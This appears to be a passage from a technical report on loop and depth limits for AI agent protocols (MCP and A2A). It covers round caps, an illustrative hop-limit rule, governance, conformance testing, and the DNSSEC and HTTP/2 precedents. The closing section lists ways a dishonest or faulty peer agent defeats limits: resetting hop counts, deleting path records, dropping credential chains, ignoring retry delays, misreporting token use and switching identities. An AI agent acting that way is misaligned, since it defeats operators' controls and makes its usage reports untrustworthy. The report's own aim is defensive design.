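| Cap | Ordinary calls cut off | Rounds spent on the three loops |
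|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 18 |
| 7 | 0 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 |

A cap of 7 is one above the percentile and cuts off none of the ordinary calls. A cap of 4 would save another nine rounds but cut off 17 travellers partway through a reservation, which is worthwhile only if a round is very expensive.

Even lowering the cap from 10 to 7 saves only nine rounds in 10,000 calls, so it hardly matters in normal operation. It becomes worthwhile in a widespread failure. For example, if a faulty update made every call loop, 10,000 calls would take 70,000 rounds instead of 100,000. A circuit breaker would save far more, provided it counted a call that reached the cap as a failure.

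A small sample can't give a reliable estimate of a high percentile. With 200 calls, the 99.9th percentile is just the longest call in the sample. A company with little traffic should keep the library's default until it has several thousand calls that included questions.

The old cap can also make it impossible to see how many rounds a legitimate call needs. If one of the three stopped calls had been a long group booking, the company would know only that the booking needed more than ten rounds. To find out how many, the company could raise the cap for a small share of its traffic and add a time limit in case of a loop.

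After the change, the company can learn more from the share of calls that reach the cap than from the cap itself. It would expect about 3 calls in 10,000 to reach it. If that rose to 40 in 10,000, the company could check the records of the last question to see whether the tool was now asking for more information or had started to repeat itself. It would have a reason to raise the cap only if the tool was asking for more information.

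The same method works for a depth limit or a cap on model runs, but each kind of task needs its own measurement. A research task may routinely delegate four levels deep while a booking task needs three, and a combined percentile would mostly reflect whichever task was more common.

### Lowering a limit together

A library's maintainers can change the limit for thousands of applications in one release. A vendor that lowers the limit alone takes a commercial risk, because a tool that needs more rounds than the new limit allows will seem broken only in that vendor's client. Makers of DNS software faced this problem in 2021 and lowered a limit together.

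The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Programs called resolvers look up the names, and many check signatures on the answers under a system called DNSSEC. An NSEC3 record proves that a name doesn't exist. It contains hashes instead of names, so outsiders can't easily list every name in a domain. The domain's owner can require extra iterations of the hash, and every resolver that checks the record has to repeat them.

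The original standard, RFC 5155 from 2008, allowed up to 2,500 extra iterations for the longest keys, which a hostile domain could use to keep resolvers busy. In 2021, the makers of several resolvers, including PowerDNS Recursor and Knot Resolver, lowered their limit to 150. Their resolvers treated any domain above that limit as unsigned, so people could still reach it, but without the protection of DNSSEC.

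RFC 9276, which the IETF published in August 2022, requires domain owners who use NSEC3 to set the number of extra iterations to zero. It also lets resolvers treat a domain with any higher number as unsigned. The major resolvers had already stopped honouring high iteration counts before the RFC came out, which gave domain owners a practical reason to reduce theirs.

The resolver makers could do this because a small number of programs handled much of the world's traffic, and because a domain above the limit still resolved, though it lost a protection. MCP's maintainers have the first advantage, since every SDK in the table above except FastMCP belongs to the same project. They lack the second, because a call that reaches a round cap fails outright, perhaps after the traveller has answered seven questions.

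A client also can't tell in advance how many rounds a call will need, whereas an NSEC3 record contains its iteration count, so a resolver can refuse it before doing the work. A hop count can also be checked before the work starts, so a depth limit is easier to lower than a round cap.

To lower the round cap from 10 to 7, SDK maintainers could first release a version that still allows 10 rounds but logs a warning from the eighth round on. This would give tool developers time to combine their questions, and the maintainers could ask developers of large hosts how often the warning appeared. If it was rare, all the SDKs could adopt the lower cap in the same month, with a setting for hosts that still needed 10 rounds.

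## Writing the limit into a specification

A default protects only the applications that keep it. If the MCP and A2A specifications contained a hop limit, every conforming agent would have to support it, whichever SDK its developer used. The rule would have to define what counts as a hop, where the count starts, who may change the limit and what happens when calls branch. It would also have to define which error a refused caller gets, what a missing field means and how new agents treat older ones.

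The following rule is this report's own illustration. Neither protocol contains it, and the field names and numbers are placeholders.

1. A call is a request to run a tool, or a message to an agent that doesn't continue an existing task. Every call MUST carry `hop`, a whole number of at least 1. A repeat of a call carries the same `hop` as the original.
2. A call that comes directly from a user's request has a `hop` of 1. Any other call has a `hop` one higher than the highest among the calls that led to it.
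3. Every receiver MUST have a hop limit, which its operator can set anywhere from 3 to 20. The default is 5.
4. A call MAY carry `maxHop`. The receiver applies the smaller of `maxHop` and its own limit, and MUST NOT pass on a larger `maxHop` than that.
5. When one call leads to several others, each of them carries the full `maxHop`.
6. If `hop` is greater than the limit, the receiver MUST return the error `HopLimitExceeded`, with the `hop` and the limit, before it runs a model or a tool. The caller MUST NOT repeat the call.
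7. If `hop` is missing and the caller declares an older protocol version, the receiver treats the call as hop 1. If the caller declares a version that includes this rule, the receiver MUST reject the call as malformed.

### Trying the rule on the booking

Ghumare points out that an A2A agent can answer a request that takes little work with a plain message, without creating a task. If the specification defined a call as "a request that starts a task", which would be simpler, the booking agent couldn't decide whether to send a count, because it can't know in advance which answer it will get. Two agents that always answered with plain messages could also send each other requests forever without any of them counting as a call.

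The obvious wording for the starting value, "the host sets `hop` to 1", is worse because it lets the hotel agent reset the count at hop 3. The hotel agent is an MCP host when it searches for rooms, so it would be following that wording exactly.

The wording "led to" is also deliberate. Suppose the hotel agent queues a search, and a separate program sends it a minute later. If the rule covered only calls that an agent makes while serving another call, that program could restart the count at 1.

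The room search might also combine several queries into one call to a rates service. If the queries arrived at hops 3, 3 and 5, the combined call has a `hop` of 6, one more than the highest, and a service with a limit of 5 refuses all three. If the room search sends the deepest query separately, only that query is refused. Basing `hop` on the lowest number instead would lower a looping query's count each time it was combined with ordinary queries, so the loop might never reach the limit.

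The specification must use "greater than" for the comparison, so that a receiver refuses only calls that exceed the limit. With a limit of 3, a receiver that also refused calls that reached the limit would block all six tool calls in the booking.

Any company on the path can tighten the limit for everything below it. If the assistant sends a `maxHop` of 50 and the booking agent's own limit is 5, the booking agent passes on at most 5. A hotel agent with a limit of 10 must then also stop at 5. The rule doesn't prevent a dishonest agent from writing a higher number, and detecting that requires a signed credential.

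Because each branch gets the full `maxHop`, the rule doesn't limit width. The runaway tree of 631 calls from the first section is only three deep, so the rule allows it. To stop it, the specification could add an allowance of calls that each agent divides among the agents it calls. If the assistant starts with 12 calls, it uses one to reach the booking agent and passes on 11. The booking agent uses three to reach its suppliers and divides the remaining eight into 3, 3 and 2, which is enough for two tools each. The specification would have to forbid shares that add up to more than the remainder, since rounding 8 ÷ 3 up for every supplier would hand out nine.

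An allowance would also need its own definition of a call. A retry keeps the same hop count, but it should still use one call from the allowance. Otherwise a tree could retry a failing tool indefinitely and still be within its limit.

The error includes the `hop` so that a caller can tell whether the refused call was its own or one further down. Without it, if the room search refuses a call at hop 3 and the hotel agent forwards the error, the booking agent might conclude that its own call, at hop 2, was too deep. The rule also requires an error where A2A would allow a task in the "rejected" state, so callers have only one place to check.

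The protocol version partly solves the earlier problem of missing counts by letting a receiver recognize older clients. A caller that declares a new version but sends no count is faulty, so the receiver can refuse it without locking out older clients. The bug Solace describes, in which a program reads the count under the wrong name, would then cause an error on the first call.

An older package agent would still restart the three-agent cycle at hop 1, and this gap may last for years. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecating an MCP feature and removing it, or 90 days if attackers are exploiting it or a security advisory covers it and no other fix exists. Even after the removal, an SDK may keep supporting the revisions that had the feature. The policy records that large implementers called indefinite support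 for past versions "corrosive tech debt", so they have a reason to end that support.

### MUST or SHOULD, and how firm a number

RFC 2119 advises reserving its keywords for rules that software needs in order to work together, or that limit harmful behaviour. Its example of harmful behaviour is excessive retransmission, which is similar to the problem that interaction limits address.

A MUST matters more for passing on the count than for refusing calls. Suppose all three agents in the cycle pass on the count, but only the booking agent has a limit, set to 5. It receives calls at hops 1, 4 and 7 and refuses the third, so the cycle ends after six accepted calls. Now suppose all three agents have a limit of 5, but passing on the count is only a SHOULD, and the hotel agent leaves it out for what its developer considers a valid reason. The count then restarts on every lap and never reaches the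 limit, so the cycle continues.

SHOULD is easier to defend than MUST for refusals by simple tools. A room search tool that only reads a database can't extend the chain, and a MUST would require changes to a very large number of MCP servers for little benefit. A specification author could require the check for any party that makes further calls and recommend it for the rest.

If the specification fixes the number, callers can plan around it and testers know what to expect. But the number is then slow to change. DNSSEC's 2008 limit of 2,500 iterations stayed in the standard until 2022, and SIP's engineers kept its limit at 70 hops because a lower number might have broken existing networks.

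Requiring a limit without giving a number has the opposite problem, because any number conforms, however high. The range in the illustrative rule is a compromise. Its upper end stops operators from setting the limit so high that it has no effect. Its lower end guarantees that a three-level booking will run on every conforming agent, which matters to the assistant's developers because they can't inspect the suppliers' settings.

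A range will still be wrong for some users. A company whose research agents need 25 levels would have to connect some of them by other means or break the rule.

### A limit that counts open requests

HTTP/2, the 2015 version of the web's protocol, shows how software can obey a limit while the total work keeps growing. It sends many requests over one connection, each in its own stream. A server can cap the number of streams a client has open at once, and the standard recommends a cap of at least 100. Closed streams don't count toward the cap, so a client that keeps closing streams and opening new ones can keep sending requests without exceeding it.

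In 2023, attackers sent requests and cancelled them immediately. Each cancellation closed a stream and made room for another, so the clients stayed within the cap on open streams. But the servers had already started work on the cancelled requests, and many had passed them on to other machines. Google measured one attack at 398 million requests a second.

Server developers responded by counting cancellations and closing the connection when a client made too many. Some also kept a cancelled request in the count until the work on it had stopped. The second method is more robust, because counting the client's cancellations misses a variant that researchers described in 2025, in which the client sends faulty messages that cause the server itself to cancel the streams. In HTTP/3, the server instead limits the total number of streams a client may open over a connection, and the client has to wait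 for the server to raise that limit before opening more.

The same loophole can appear in a cap on A2A tasks. Suppose the hotel agent accepts ten open tasks from each caller, and every task starts a 30-second model run. If the booking agent cancels each task after one second but the runs continue, it can start ten new tasks every second. After 30 seconds, 300 model runs are in progress, though the caller has never had more than ten open tasks. A specification should therefore count a task as open until its work has stopped, whatever state the task is in. It should also limit how many tasks a caller may start in a given period, because even properly cancelled work uses resources.

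### Core protocol or extension

An author who can't get a rule into the core protocol can publish it as an extension. A2A's *Extensions* explains that an agent declares each one in its Agent Card. A hop limit might look like this:

```
"capabilities": {
  "extensions": [{
    "uri": "urn:example:hop-limit:v1",
    "description": "Carries and checks a hop count",
    "required": false,
    "params": { "limit": 5 }
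  }]
}
```

A client can read the limit from the card before it calls, rather than learning it from an error. The client activates the extension by listing its identifier in a request header, and the agent's response lists the extensions it has activated. The current header is `A2A-Extensions`, but the July 2025 text used `X-A2A-Extensions`, so an agent that reads only one name could miss the request. An extension can't add fields to A2A's core data structures, so the count has to go in the metadata.

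Extensions are inactive by default, and an agent can ignore any it doesn't support. If the card marks an extension as required, the agent should reject clients that don't activate it. A booking agent could mark the hop limit as required to refuse the package agent's uncounted call, but it would also turn away every assistant that hasn't adopted the extension. Under A2A's guidance, developers should use this flag only for functions that are fundamental to what the agent does and to its security.

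MCP extensions work in much the same way. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, the client lists the extensions it supports in every request, and the server lists its own when the client asks what the server can do. If only one side supports an extension, that side either falls back to the core protocol or rejects the request. SDKs can conform to MCP without supporting any extensions, and any they do support must be off until a developer turns them on.

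An optional extension works well for a feature that concerns two parties, such as a richer display of search results, but a hop limit concerns every agent in the chain. The assistant can confirm that the booking agent supports the extension, but A2A doesn't let it see the hotel agent or the package agent. If each agent had an 80% chance of supporting it, the chance that all three agents in the cycle did would be about 51% (0.8³). At 95% each, it would be about 86%. These figures assume that agents adopt the extension independently. The real chance may be lower where the limit is needed, because a developer who hasn't thought about loops is less likely to turn on an optional protection against them.

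Extensions can still be useful for gathering evidence. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that records an agent's calls to tools and other agents. If those agents support it too, their records can nest inside the first one, so the assistant could eventually see much of the call tree. A specification author needs to know how deep ordinary tasks go, and these records could show that, although they can't block further calls. *A2A Extensions* also describes an implementation by Identity Machines that checks a policy, which can include a budget, before an agent accepts a task.

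### Who decides

Changes to MCP's specification go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). Anyone can write one, but a maintainer has to sponsor it. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Model Context Protocol lists Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey, Kurtis Van Gent, Clare Liguori, Paul Carleton and Nick Cooper as Core Maintainers. The two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, also belong to the group and can veto any decision. Seats belong to individuals and none is reserved for a company, which is meant to prevent one organisation from capturing the project. But maintainers can work for companies involved in AI, and Model Context Protocol (2026) lists Liguori's employer as Amazon Web Services and Delimarsky's as Anthropic.

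Working groups prepare proposals and coordinate the software. The SDK Working Group, led by Felix Weinberger of Anthropic, can recommend common designs to the SDKs, but its charter makes this guidance advisory. Each SDK's maintainers decide on its interface and releases. The group could suggest that every client lower its round cap in the same month, but it couldn't require this. A binding limit would need a SEP, and a SEP that changes the core protocol needs a matching conformance test before it becomes final.

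The Core Maintainers will review a proposal for an official MCP extension only after its author has a working version in at least one official SDK. Later updates to the extension don't need their review.

Companies hold the eight seats on A2A's Technical Steering Committee. In March 2026, the members were Todd Segal (Google), Darrel Miller (Microsoft), Luca Muscariello (Cisco), Abhimanyu Siwach (Amazon Web Services), Stephen Petschulat (Salesforce), Sean Hughes (ServiceNow), Sivakumar N. (SAP) and a representative of IBM Research. To make an experimental extension official, its supporters need a production-quality implementation, evidence of interest and a commitment to maintain it. Half of the committee's voting members must then be present and a majority of those present must approve, so three votes could be enough.

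That list predates A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, so the seats may have changed. A hop limit that crossed from A2A to MCP would need approval from both projects. They share a foundation, whose Governing Board handles strategy, budget and membership policy, according to Techzine, but one project gives seats to companies and the other to individuals. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) nevertheless describes the foundation's projects as governed in the same way.

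The IETF has no company seats, and anyone can join its discussions. On 23 July 2026 it held a meeting on forming a working group for agent communication protocols, with Leslie Daigle and Orie Steele as chairs and Charles Eckel as the responsible area director. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants strongly supported forming a group but didn't support the scope as written, and they disagreed about what the group should produce. The organisers expect to coordinate with outside projects through people who take part in both the group and those projects. Until the IETF charters a group, it has no obvious place to specify a hop limit that covers both MCP and A2A.

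### What has happened to proposals so far

Besides the drafts on credentials described earlier, two more individual drafts address delegation. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes an HTTP header that contains a chain of delegations. Each link has to narrow the permissions, and none may extend the expiry time. *HDP Agentic Delegation* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed record of every hop. Helixar Labs documents an optional `max_hops` field in the same design. When a chain reaches that number of hops, someone has to authorize it again.

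Asking for new authorization is a good way to handle cases where the required depth is hard to predict. A hotel agent that needed one more level could pass the request up to the traveller instead of failing. This would work only if such requests were rare.

| Rule or proposal | What it limits | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's SEP-2260 | When a server may ask the client for something | Accepted, and the 2026-07-28 revision went further |
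| MCP's advice on tool loops | Iterations in sampling | Still in the text, but deprecated along with sampling |
| A maximum for MCP's rounds of questions | Rounds in one call | Absent from the final text, so SDKs set their own |
| Niyikiza's `del_max_depth` | Delegations | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |
| Hassan's delegation header | Permissions and expiry at each link | Individual draft, expires 6 March 2027 |
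| `max_hops` from Helixar Labs | Hops before a new authorization | Optional field. The related individual draft expires 9 April 2027 |

The proposal MCP accepted restricted who could start an exchange, and that rule is the same for every workload. Numeric limits have remained recommendations, SDK defaults or drafts.

The advice on tool loops could disappear without anyone deciding against it. Under Delimarsky's policy, the Core Maintainers can decide to remove a deprecated feature without a new SEP. When they remove sampling, its advice on iteration limits will go too, unless someone proposes a new place for it.

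### Leaving limits to implementers

Workloads differ so much that any common limit will be wrong for many of them. Implementers also know their own costs, and several have already added their own controls. Nous Research caps turns in Hermes, Solace counts call depth, and Microsoft's *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention* adds a component that checks for escalating exchanges between agents and interrupts them.

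MCP's maintainers have also been making the core protocol smaller. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) describes the deprecation of sampling, logging and roots as a welcome sign that the protocol is leaving surrounding concerns to other systems. Caution about additions is reasonable because one of MCP's design principles is that removing something from the specification is nearly impossible.

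The best argument against a hop limit in the core protocol is the history of roots, which let a client tell a server which folders to use. Park (2026) explains in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* that roots were only guidance. The protocol didn't confine a server to those folders, so developers who relied on roots could mistake them for a security boundary. An unsigned hop count has the same weakness, because any agent can ignore or change it.

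A company can replace roots with its own settings, such as a list of permitted folders on the server, but it can't replace a hop count this way. The booking agent can't work out its position in the tree from anything on its own computers, so it depends on a number that the package agent sends. This works only if both companies use the same field in the same way. The limits that implementers have added on their own don't provide such a shared field. Hermes can't interpret a count from Solace, and a detector at one company can monitor only that company's conversations.

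The objection about workloads applies to the value of the limit and much less to the field that carries the hop count. MCP's 2026-07-28 revision already makes a similar separation for monitoring. It fixed the names of the trace identifiers and left each company to decide what to record. A specification could likewise fix the name of the hop count, the definition of a call, the rule for increasing the count and the error for exceeding the limit, and let each operator choose the limit itself. The booking company could then accept five levels and a research company fifteen, and each could still read the other's count.

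## Testing whether an implementation keeps the limit

A conformance test is an automated check that an implementation behaves as the specification requires. The test program acts as the other party in the exchange, records the messages and compares them with the rules.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* describes the official conformance tests for MCP. To test a server, the test program connects as a client, sends requests and checks the responses. To test a client, it starts its own server, launches the client with that server's address and checks the messages that arrive. By default, a client test stops after 30 seconds.

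Before the tests can run on an SDK, its maintainers have to build an example server and client with it. *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposed testing servers first because most SDK users build servers. Client tests came later, although the client has to stop answering an endless series of questions.

Harper and Weinberger also proposed three tiers of SDK. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, an SDK must pass every test for Tier 1 and 80% of tests for Tier 2, while Tier 3 has no minimum. Documentation, stable releases and the speed of bug fixes also count. Maintainers assess their own SDK first, and the SDK Working Group makes the final decision. The group may move an SDK down a tier if tests fail continuously for four weeks, and one such test is enough to move an SDK out of Tier 1.

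SEP-2484 requires a Model Context Protocol proposal that changes observable behaviour to have a matching test before it becomes final, and the reference implementation must pass that test. The protocol also requires a file that lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, each with a test or a reason for not testing it. A MAY needs no test. If an implementation breaks a SHOULD, the suite reports a warning, not a failure, so an SDK could ignore a recommended rate limit and still score 100%.

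Where a test and the specification disagree, the specification prevails. The suite therefore can't impose a limit that the specification lacks.

### What a score of 20% meant

In an audit on 19 August 2026, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of the 50 client tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. OAuth tests accounted for 38 of the 40 failures. The client passed 9 of the 11 tests that didn't involve OAuth.

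The SDK is in Tier 3 partly because of its client score and because it has never had a stable release. The 20% score fairly measures how much the client still lacks, but it doesn't show how the client would behave in a loop.

Conversely, an SDK can score well overall while failing every test of a limit. Suppose MCP added ten server tests for a hop limit, and the PHP SDK failed them all. It would still pass 67 of 77 tests, or 87%, which is enough for Tier 2.

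### Whether the MCP tests cover limits

mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, from an independently developed MCP library, lists what the official suite tested and left out in June 2026 for twelve proposals. For multi round-trip requests, the suite tested 17 requirements and excluded 16. None of the 33 caps the number of rounds, because the specification has no such cap.

One of the 17 tests checks that a server asks again when the client leaves out an answer. Asking again keeps a faulty exchange going, and no test checks whether either side ever stops.

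The list also contains no test of rate limits, and it omits the advice on iteration limits in sampling. SEP-2484 isn't retroactive, so older rules can stay in the specification without a test.

The client tests seem to include one limit on repetition. The PHP SDK's list of OAuth gaps mentions a retry limit for permission requests, which suggests that the suite can check whether a client stops retrying.

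Several exclusions matter for interaction limits:

| Requirement | Reason for the exclusion | How a test might still check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the depth of a tool's schema, or the time spent checking it | The limit is internal | Send deeper and deeper schemas and measure the response time |
| Vary and increase the delay between requests when polling | The behaviour is on the client's side | Record when each request reaches the test server |
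| Stop work after a cancellation | The test program can't see the work | Give the server a task that repeatedly calls the test program |
| Return a suitable error from a gateway | The suite tests only clients and servers | Put the gateway between a test client and a test server |

The reason for excluding the polling rule is weak, because the test program already acts as the server and could easily compare the arrival times. The cancellation rule is much harder to test, because once a client closes the connection, the server has no channel left to show that it stopped.

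A specification should describe a hop limit in terms of messages so that it can be tested. A test program can easily check for a particular error at a particular hop count, but the requirement "Every receiver MUST have a hop limit" can't be checked on its own.

Whether a hop limit belongs to the core protocol or an extension also affects an SDK's score. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP SDK Tier Audit*, a set of instructions for assessing SDKs, tests for drafts and extensions are only informational, so an SDK could fail every test for a hop-limit extension and remain in Tier 1.

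### The A2A test kit

A2A's test program is the Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK). According to the A2A Project's *Learn About a Requirement*, each requirement has a level (MUST, SHOULD or MAY) and an expected result, and many have a sample request. For most requirements that involve a single operation, the TCK sends the sample request over gRPC, JSON-RPC and REST and checks the responses. Requirements that involve several operations need their own tests.

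According to the A2A Project's *run-tck*, breaking a MUST requirement blocks compatibility, while breaking a SHOULD requirement counts as an expected failure and doesn't. The test kit skips a MAY requirement if the agent doesn't declare the feature.

A2A Project's *update-a2a-spec* lists the kit's requirement files, which cover subjects such as core operations, streaming, authentication and versions. None is named for depth, delegation or rate limits. One of these files might still include a test of rate limits, but A2A only recommends rate limits, so failing that test wouldn't block compatibility.

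The kit's instructions also let testers skip a test that hangs so that the rest can finish. But a missing limit can cause a hang, so a test of an interaction limit should record a hang as a failure.

The A2A project also has a newer program for testing chains of agents, described in its *ITK* (2026). The program sends the first agent a nested instruction, and each agent forwards the remainder to the next. The program then checks the route recorded in the response. The agents follow scripts, so a language model can't change the route between runs.

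By default, the route uses every connection between the agents once in each direction. With three agents, that makes six calls after the program's initial call, so the last is at hop 7. If the agents supported a hop count, the same route could test it. With a limit of 7, the run should finish, and with a limit of 5, the call at hop 6 should be refused. The program can also combine agents on A2A versions 0.3 and 1.0, which would show whether an older agent drops the count. Tests of faulty behaviour were still on the project's to-do list in May 2026.

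### A test set for a hop limit

The tests below apply the illustrative hop-limit rule to a hotel agent with a limit of 5. The test program simulates the booking agent, the tools and the model provider, so it can record every call the hotel agent makes. The hotel agent should be able to answer the requests at hops 4 and 5 without calling a tool.

| Request to the hotel agent | Expected result | Likely fault if the test fails |
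|---|---|---|
| `hop` is 4 | Accepts | The agent ignores the configured limit and uses a lower one |
| `hop` is 5 | Accepts | The code refuses calls that reach the limit, or adds one before comparing |
| `hop` is 6 | Returns `HopLimitExceeded` with both numbers, without running a model or tool | The check is missing or comes too late |
| `hop` is missing, and the caller declares an older protocol version | Accepts, and sends its next call with a `hop` of 2 | The agent shuts out older callers, or starts no count of its own |
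| `hop` is missing, and the caller declares a version with the rule | Rejects as malformed | The code replaces every missing value with 1 |
| `hop` is −1,000 | Rejects as malformed | The code checks only the upper limit |
| `hop` is 2,147,483,648 | Returns `HopLimitExceeded` | The number overflows, or the code compares text |
| `hop` is 3, and the task needs two searches | Sends both searches with a `hop` of 4 | Both searches raise the same counter, giving 4 and 5 |
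| `hop` is 3, and the room search never stops asking questions | Stops at its round cap, with a `hop` of 4 on every repeat | The agent has no round cap, or counts repeats as new hops |
| `hop` is 3 over A2A, and the search uses MCP | Sends the MCP call with a `hop` of 4 | The code drops the count or restarts it at 1 |

The negative number matters because a caller could use it to gain extra depth. If every agent accepted a starting count of −1,000, a loop could make 1,006 calls before the count passed 5.

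The very large number can expose two faults. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. In some languages, the next number wraps around to −2,147,483,648, which is below any limit. Other programs may receive the count as text and compare it without converting it to a number. "2147483648" comes before "5" in alphabetical order, so the agent would accept the call. A further test with a `hop` of 10 can tell these faults apart, because an agent that compares text would accept the call, while one whose only fault is overflow would reject it.

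For the endless questions, the test program should count the requests it receives. With a round cap of 10, it should receive exactly 11. Checking only that the exchange ended isn't enough, because the test program's own timeout may have ended it. If each round takes four seconds, a 30-second timeout will expire before the agent reaches its cap.

A cap on rounds doesn't help if a tool never answers, so the agent also needs a time limit. *One conformance suite for every MCP connection we support* describes how TYPO3, a content management system, tests for this in its MCP code. A connection that never answers must produce a failed tool result, and all the steps of one operation share a single time budget. The tests also check that no step receives a timeout value that means "wait forever". This mistake is easy to make because some libraries treat zero that way, and zero is what remains when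 a budget runs out.

### What a pass leaves open

An SDK can pass every test while an application built on it has no effective limit. According to Model Context Protocol, the Python client accepts its round cap as an argument. A developer could therefore raise the default of 10 to a million without changing the SDK's test results. TYPO3 avoids this gap for timeouts by checking the value on the client that its application builds.

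Developers can also exempt tests they expect to fail. The web framework Plain keeps a list of these exemptions, and an entry can cover one check or a whole group. If a developer exempts all ten hop-limit tests because the agent can't yet carry the count into MCP, the test run won't flag a later change that breaks the comparison at hop 5. Exempting only the failing test would avoid this.

Test programs can also require agents to include code that ordinary callers never trigger. In July 2025, the A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* required agents to keep certain tasks running for longer when the message identifier began with a particular phrase. The test may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent handles ordinary tasks.

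The biggest gap in testing is in checking the calls an agent makes to others. In the laboratory, the tester supplies the hotel agent's tools and can read the count on every outgoing call. In production, the hotel agent may also call a rates agent through an older connection that carries no count. A black-box test can't detect these calls because it covers only the messages between the tester and the agent. The hotel company can find them by recording all the traffic that leaves its network, but the booking company can't record its supplier's traffic.

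Finally, some software is never tested. Anyone may run the MCP suite, but a company with a private host does not have to.

### Self-declared results, audits and live probes

| Method | Main cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared results | Little once the tests run automatically | Faults introduced by each code change | Tests that the developer skipped or exempted |
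| Audit | Reviewers' time and a working copy of the software | Exaggerated claims and missing tests | Changes after the audit, and settings in other companies' applications |
| Live probe | Little for each service, but tests that start work need permission | Faults in services that people actually use | Private services and calls further down the chain |

Self-declared results need careful reading. mcpkit's summary gives 30 out of 30 for server tests and 0 out of 0 for client tests, so the perfect score covers only the server. A second table on the same page marks many proposals as "pass", which means that the official suite has a check for every requirement it didn't exclude. According to mcpkit, the label doesn't describe mcpkit's own results.

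An audit can also skip tests. Under the MCP audit instructions, an SDK's client tests don't run if the auditor has no command for starting the client, and the missing tests alone don't keep the SDK from a higher tier. A published result should therefore list the tests that ran as well as the pass rate.

Outside auditors can examine far more software. Arcade's *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, a vendor's conference talk from 2026, reports on 41,924 MCP servers. Arcade scanned source code with one tool, tested running servers with another, and found that 94% failed at least one check and 85% failed two or more. This suggests that a well-tested SDK doesn't guarantee a conforming server, but these figures don't separate minor faults from serious ones or show how many servers lack limits.

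Live probes can take little effort when they only read a public file. For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) looked for A2A Agent Cards at 22,341 internet hosts. Of the 20,185 that answered, 65 had a card, and 15 of those cards were at an address that current clients don't check. Lane judged that 10 of the 65 cards passed every structural check and 41 broke a firm requirement.

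The count of 41 is doubtful because Lane expected the field `additionalInterfaces` and treated `supportedInterfaces` as an error, but the A2A project's test instructions require `supportedInterfaces`. Lane's check may therefore have been out of date, and some of the cards that failed may follow the current format. A probe needs testing too, for example against a card that the official kit accepts.

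If a hop limit were an A2A extension, a probe could read the declared number from the agent's card, much as a DNS lookup reveals a domain's iteration count. Even if the card is correct, the tester has to send a call above the limit to find out whether the agent enforces it. Refusing the call uses almost none of the operator's resources. An agent that doesn't check the limit will do the work, so the tester should request a room search rather than a reservation.

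Other limits are harder to test. Testing a rate limit of 60 calls a minute takes at least 61 calls, which may use up a quota that other customers share. An outside tester can test a host's round cap only if the host connects to the tester's server.

Operators can also test their own A2A agents with UltraSkye's *a2a-compliance*, whereas the official kit is mainly for SDK authors. UltraSkye's tool compares each result with a saved one, so an operator can see when an update has broken something.

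The companies in the booking example could combine these methods. Before signing a contract, the booking company could ask each supplier to connect a copy of its agent, with its production settings, to a shared test program that runs the ten hop-limit tests. The supplier would repeat the tests after each update and publish the results, including any exemptions. With the supplier's permission, the booking company could then occasionally send the live agent a search above the limit to check that it still refuses.

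## Enforcing limits when a peer ignores or falsifies them

A supplier can pass every test with one version of its agent and run another in production. It may do this on purpose, or an update may have broken the counting. Other companies can't tell which, so "dishonest" here covers faulty software too. A dishonest peer can defeat a limit in several ways:

- It resets the hop count to 1, so everything below it looks like part of a new request.
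- It removes the path record, or only the entry that would reveal a loop.
- It drops the credential chain it received and starts a fresh one under its own credentials.
- It ignores `Retry-After` and keeps calling.
- It misreports use, for example by claiming 5,000 tokens for a job that took 50,000.
- It opens a new session or switches to another identity, so its quota starts again from zero.

### Limits with only one honest party

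Suppose the hotel agent (the caller) calls the room search (the receiver) under limits that the assistant's company (the issuer) set when the trip began. The table shows what remains of each limit if only one of the three is honest.

| Limit | Only the receiver is honest | Only the caller is honest | Only the issuer is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned hop count | Fails, because the caller can write 1 | Holds for its own calls, if the count it received was true | Fails, because any agent below can reset the count |
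| Path record | Fails, because the caller can delete entries | Works only if earlier agents left its name in the list | Fails for the same reason |
| Signed depth limit | Each chain stays within the receiver's own ceiling, but the issuer can keep starting new chains | Holds for its own delegations | Fails, because nobody checks the tokens |
| Fan-out limit | Fails, because it knows only the calls that reach it | Holds for its own calls | Fails |
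| Deadline | Holds for its own work, up to a maximum that it sets itself | It stops waiting, but the receiver may work on | It stops waiting, but the agents below may work on |
| Shared budget | Fails, because the issuer can grant the same budget twice | Holds for its own share | Fails, because nobody checks the spending |
| Retry budget | Fails, because a retry can look like a new call | Holds for its own retries | Fails |
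| Rate limit | Holds for each identity | Holds for its own calls | Fails |
| Round cap | Holds if it keeps its own count | Holds | Fails |

The issuer can't enforce anything alone, because it takes no part in the call. A signed depth limit works only if the issuer is honest and the receiver checks the chain. The limit then holds at that receiver no matter how many dishonest agents are between it and the issuer, as long as those agents don't share keys.

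### What a message can't control

An honest agent can always limit its own actions by counting the calls it sends, refusing incoming calls and stopping work after a set time. But no field in a message can limit what a dishonest agent causes elsewhere.

The hotel agent might send the room search two requests, one from a loop that has already repeated a thousand times and one that is the first search for a new traveller. If the agent fills in the same values in both, the requests are identical, so any rule based on the request alone must accept both or refuse both. Adding another field wouldn't help, because the hotel agent would fill that in too.

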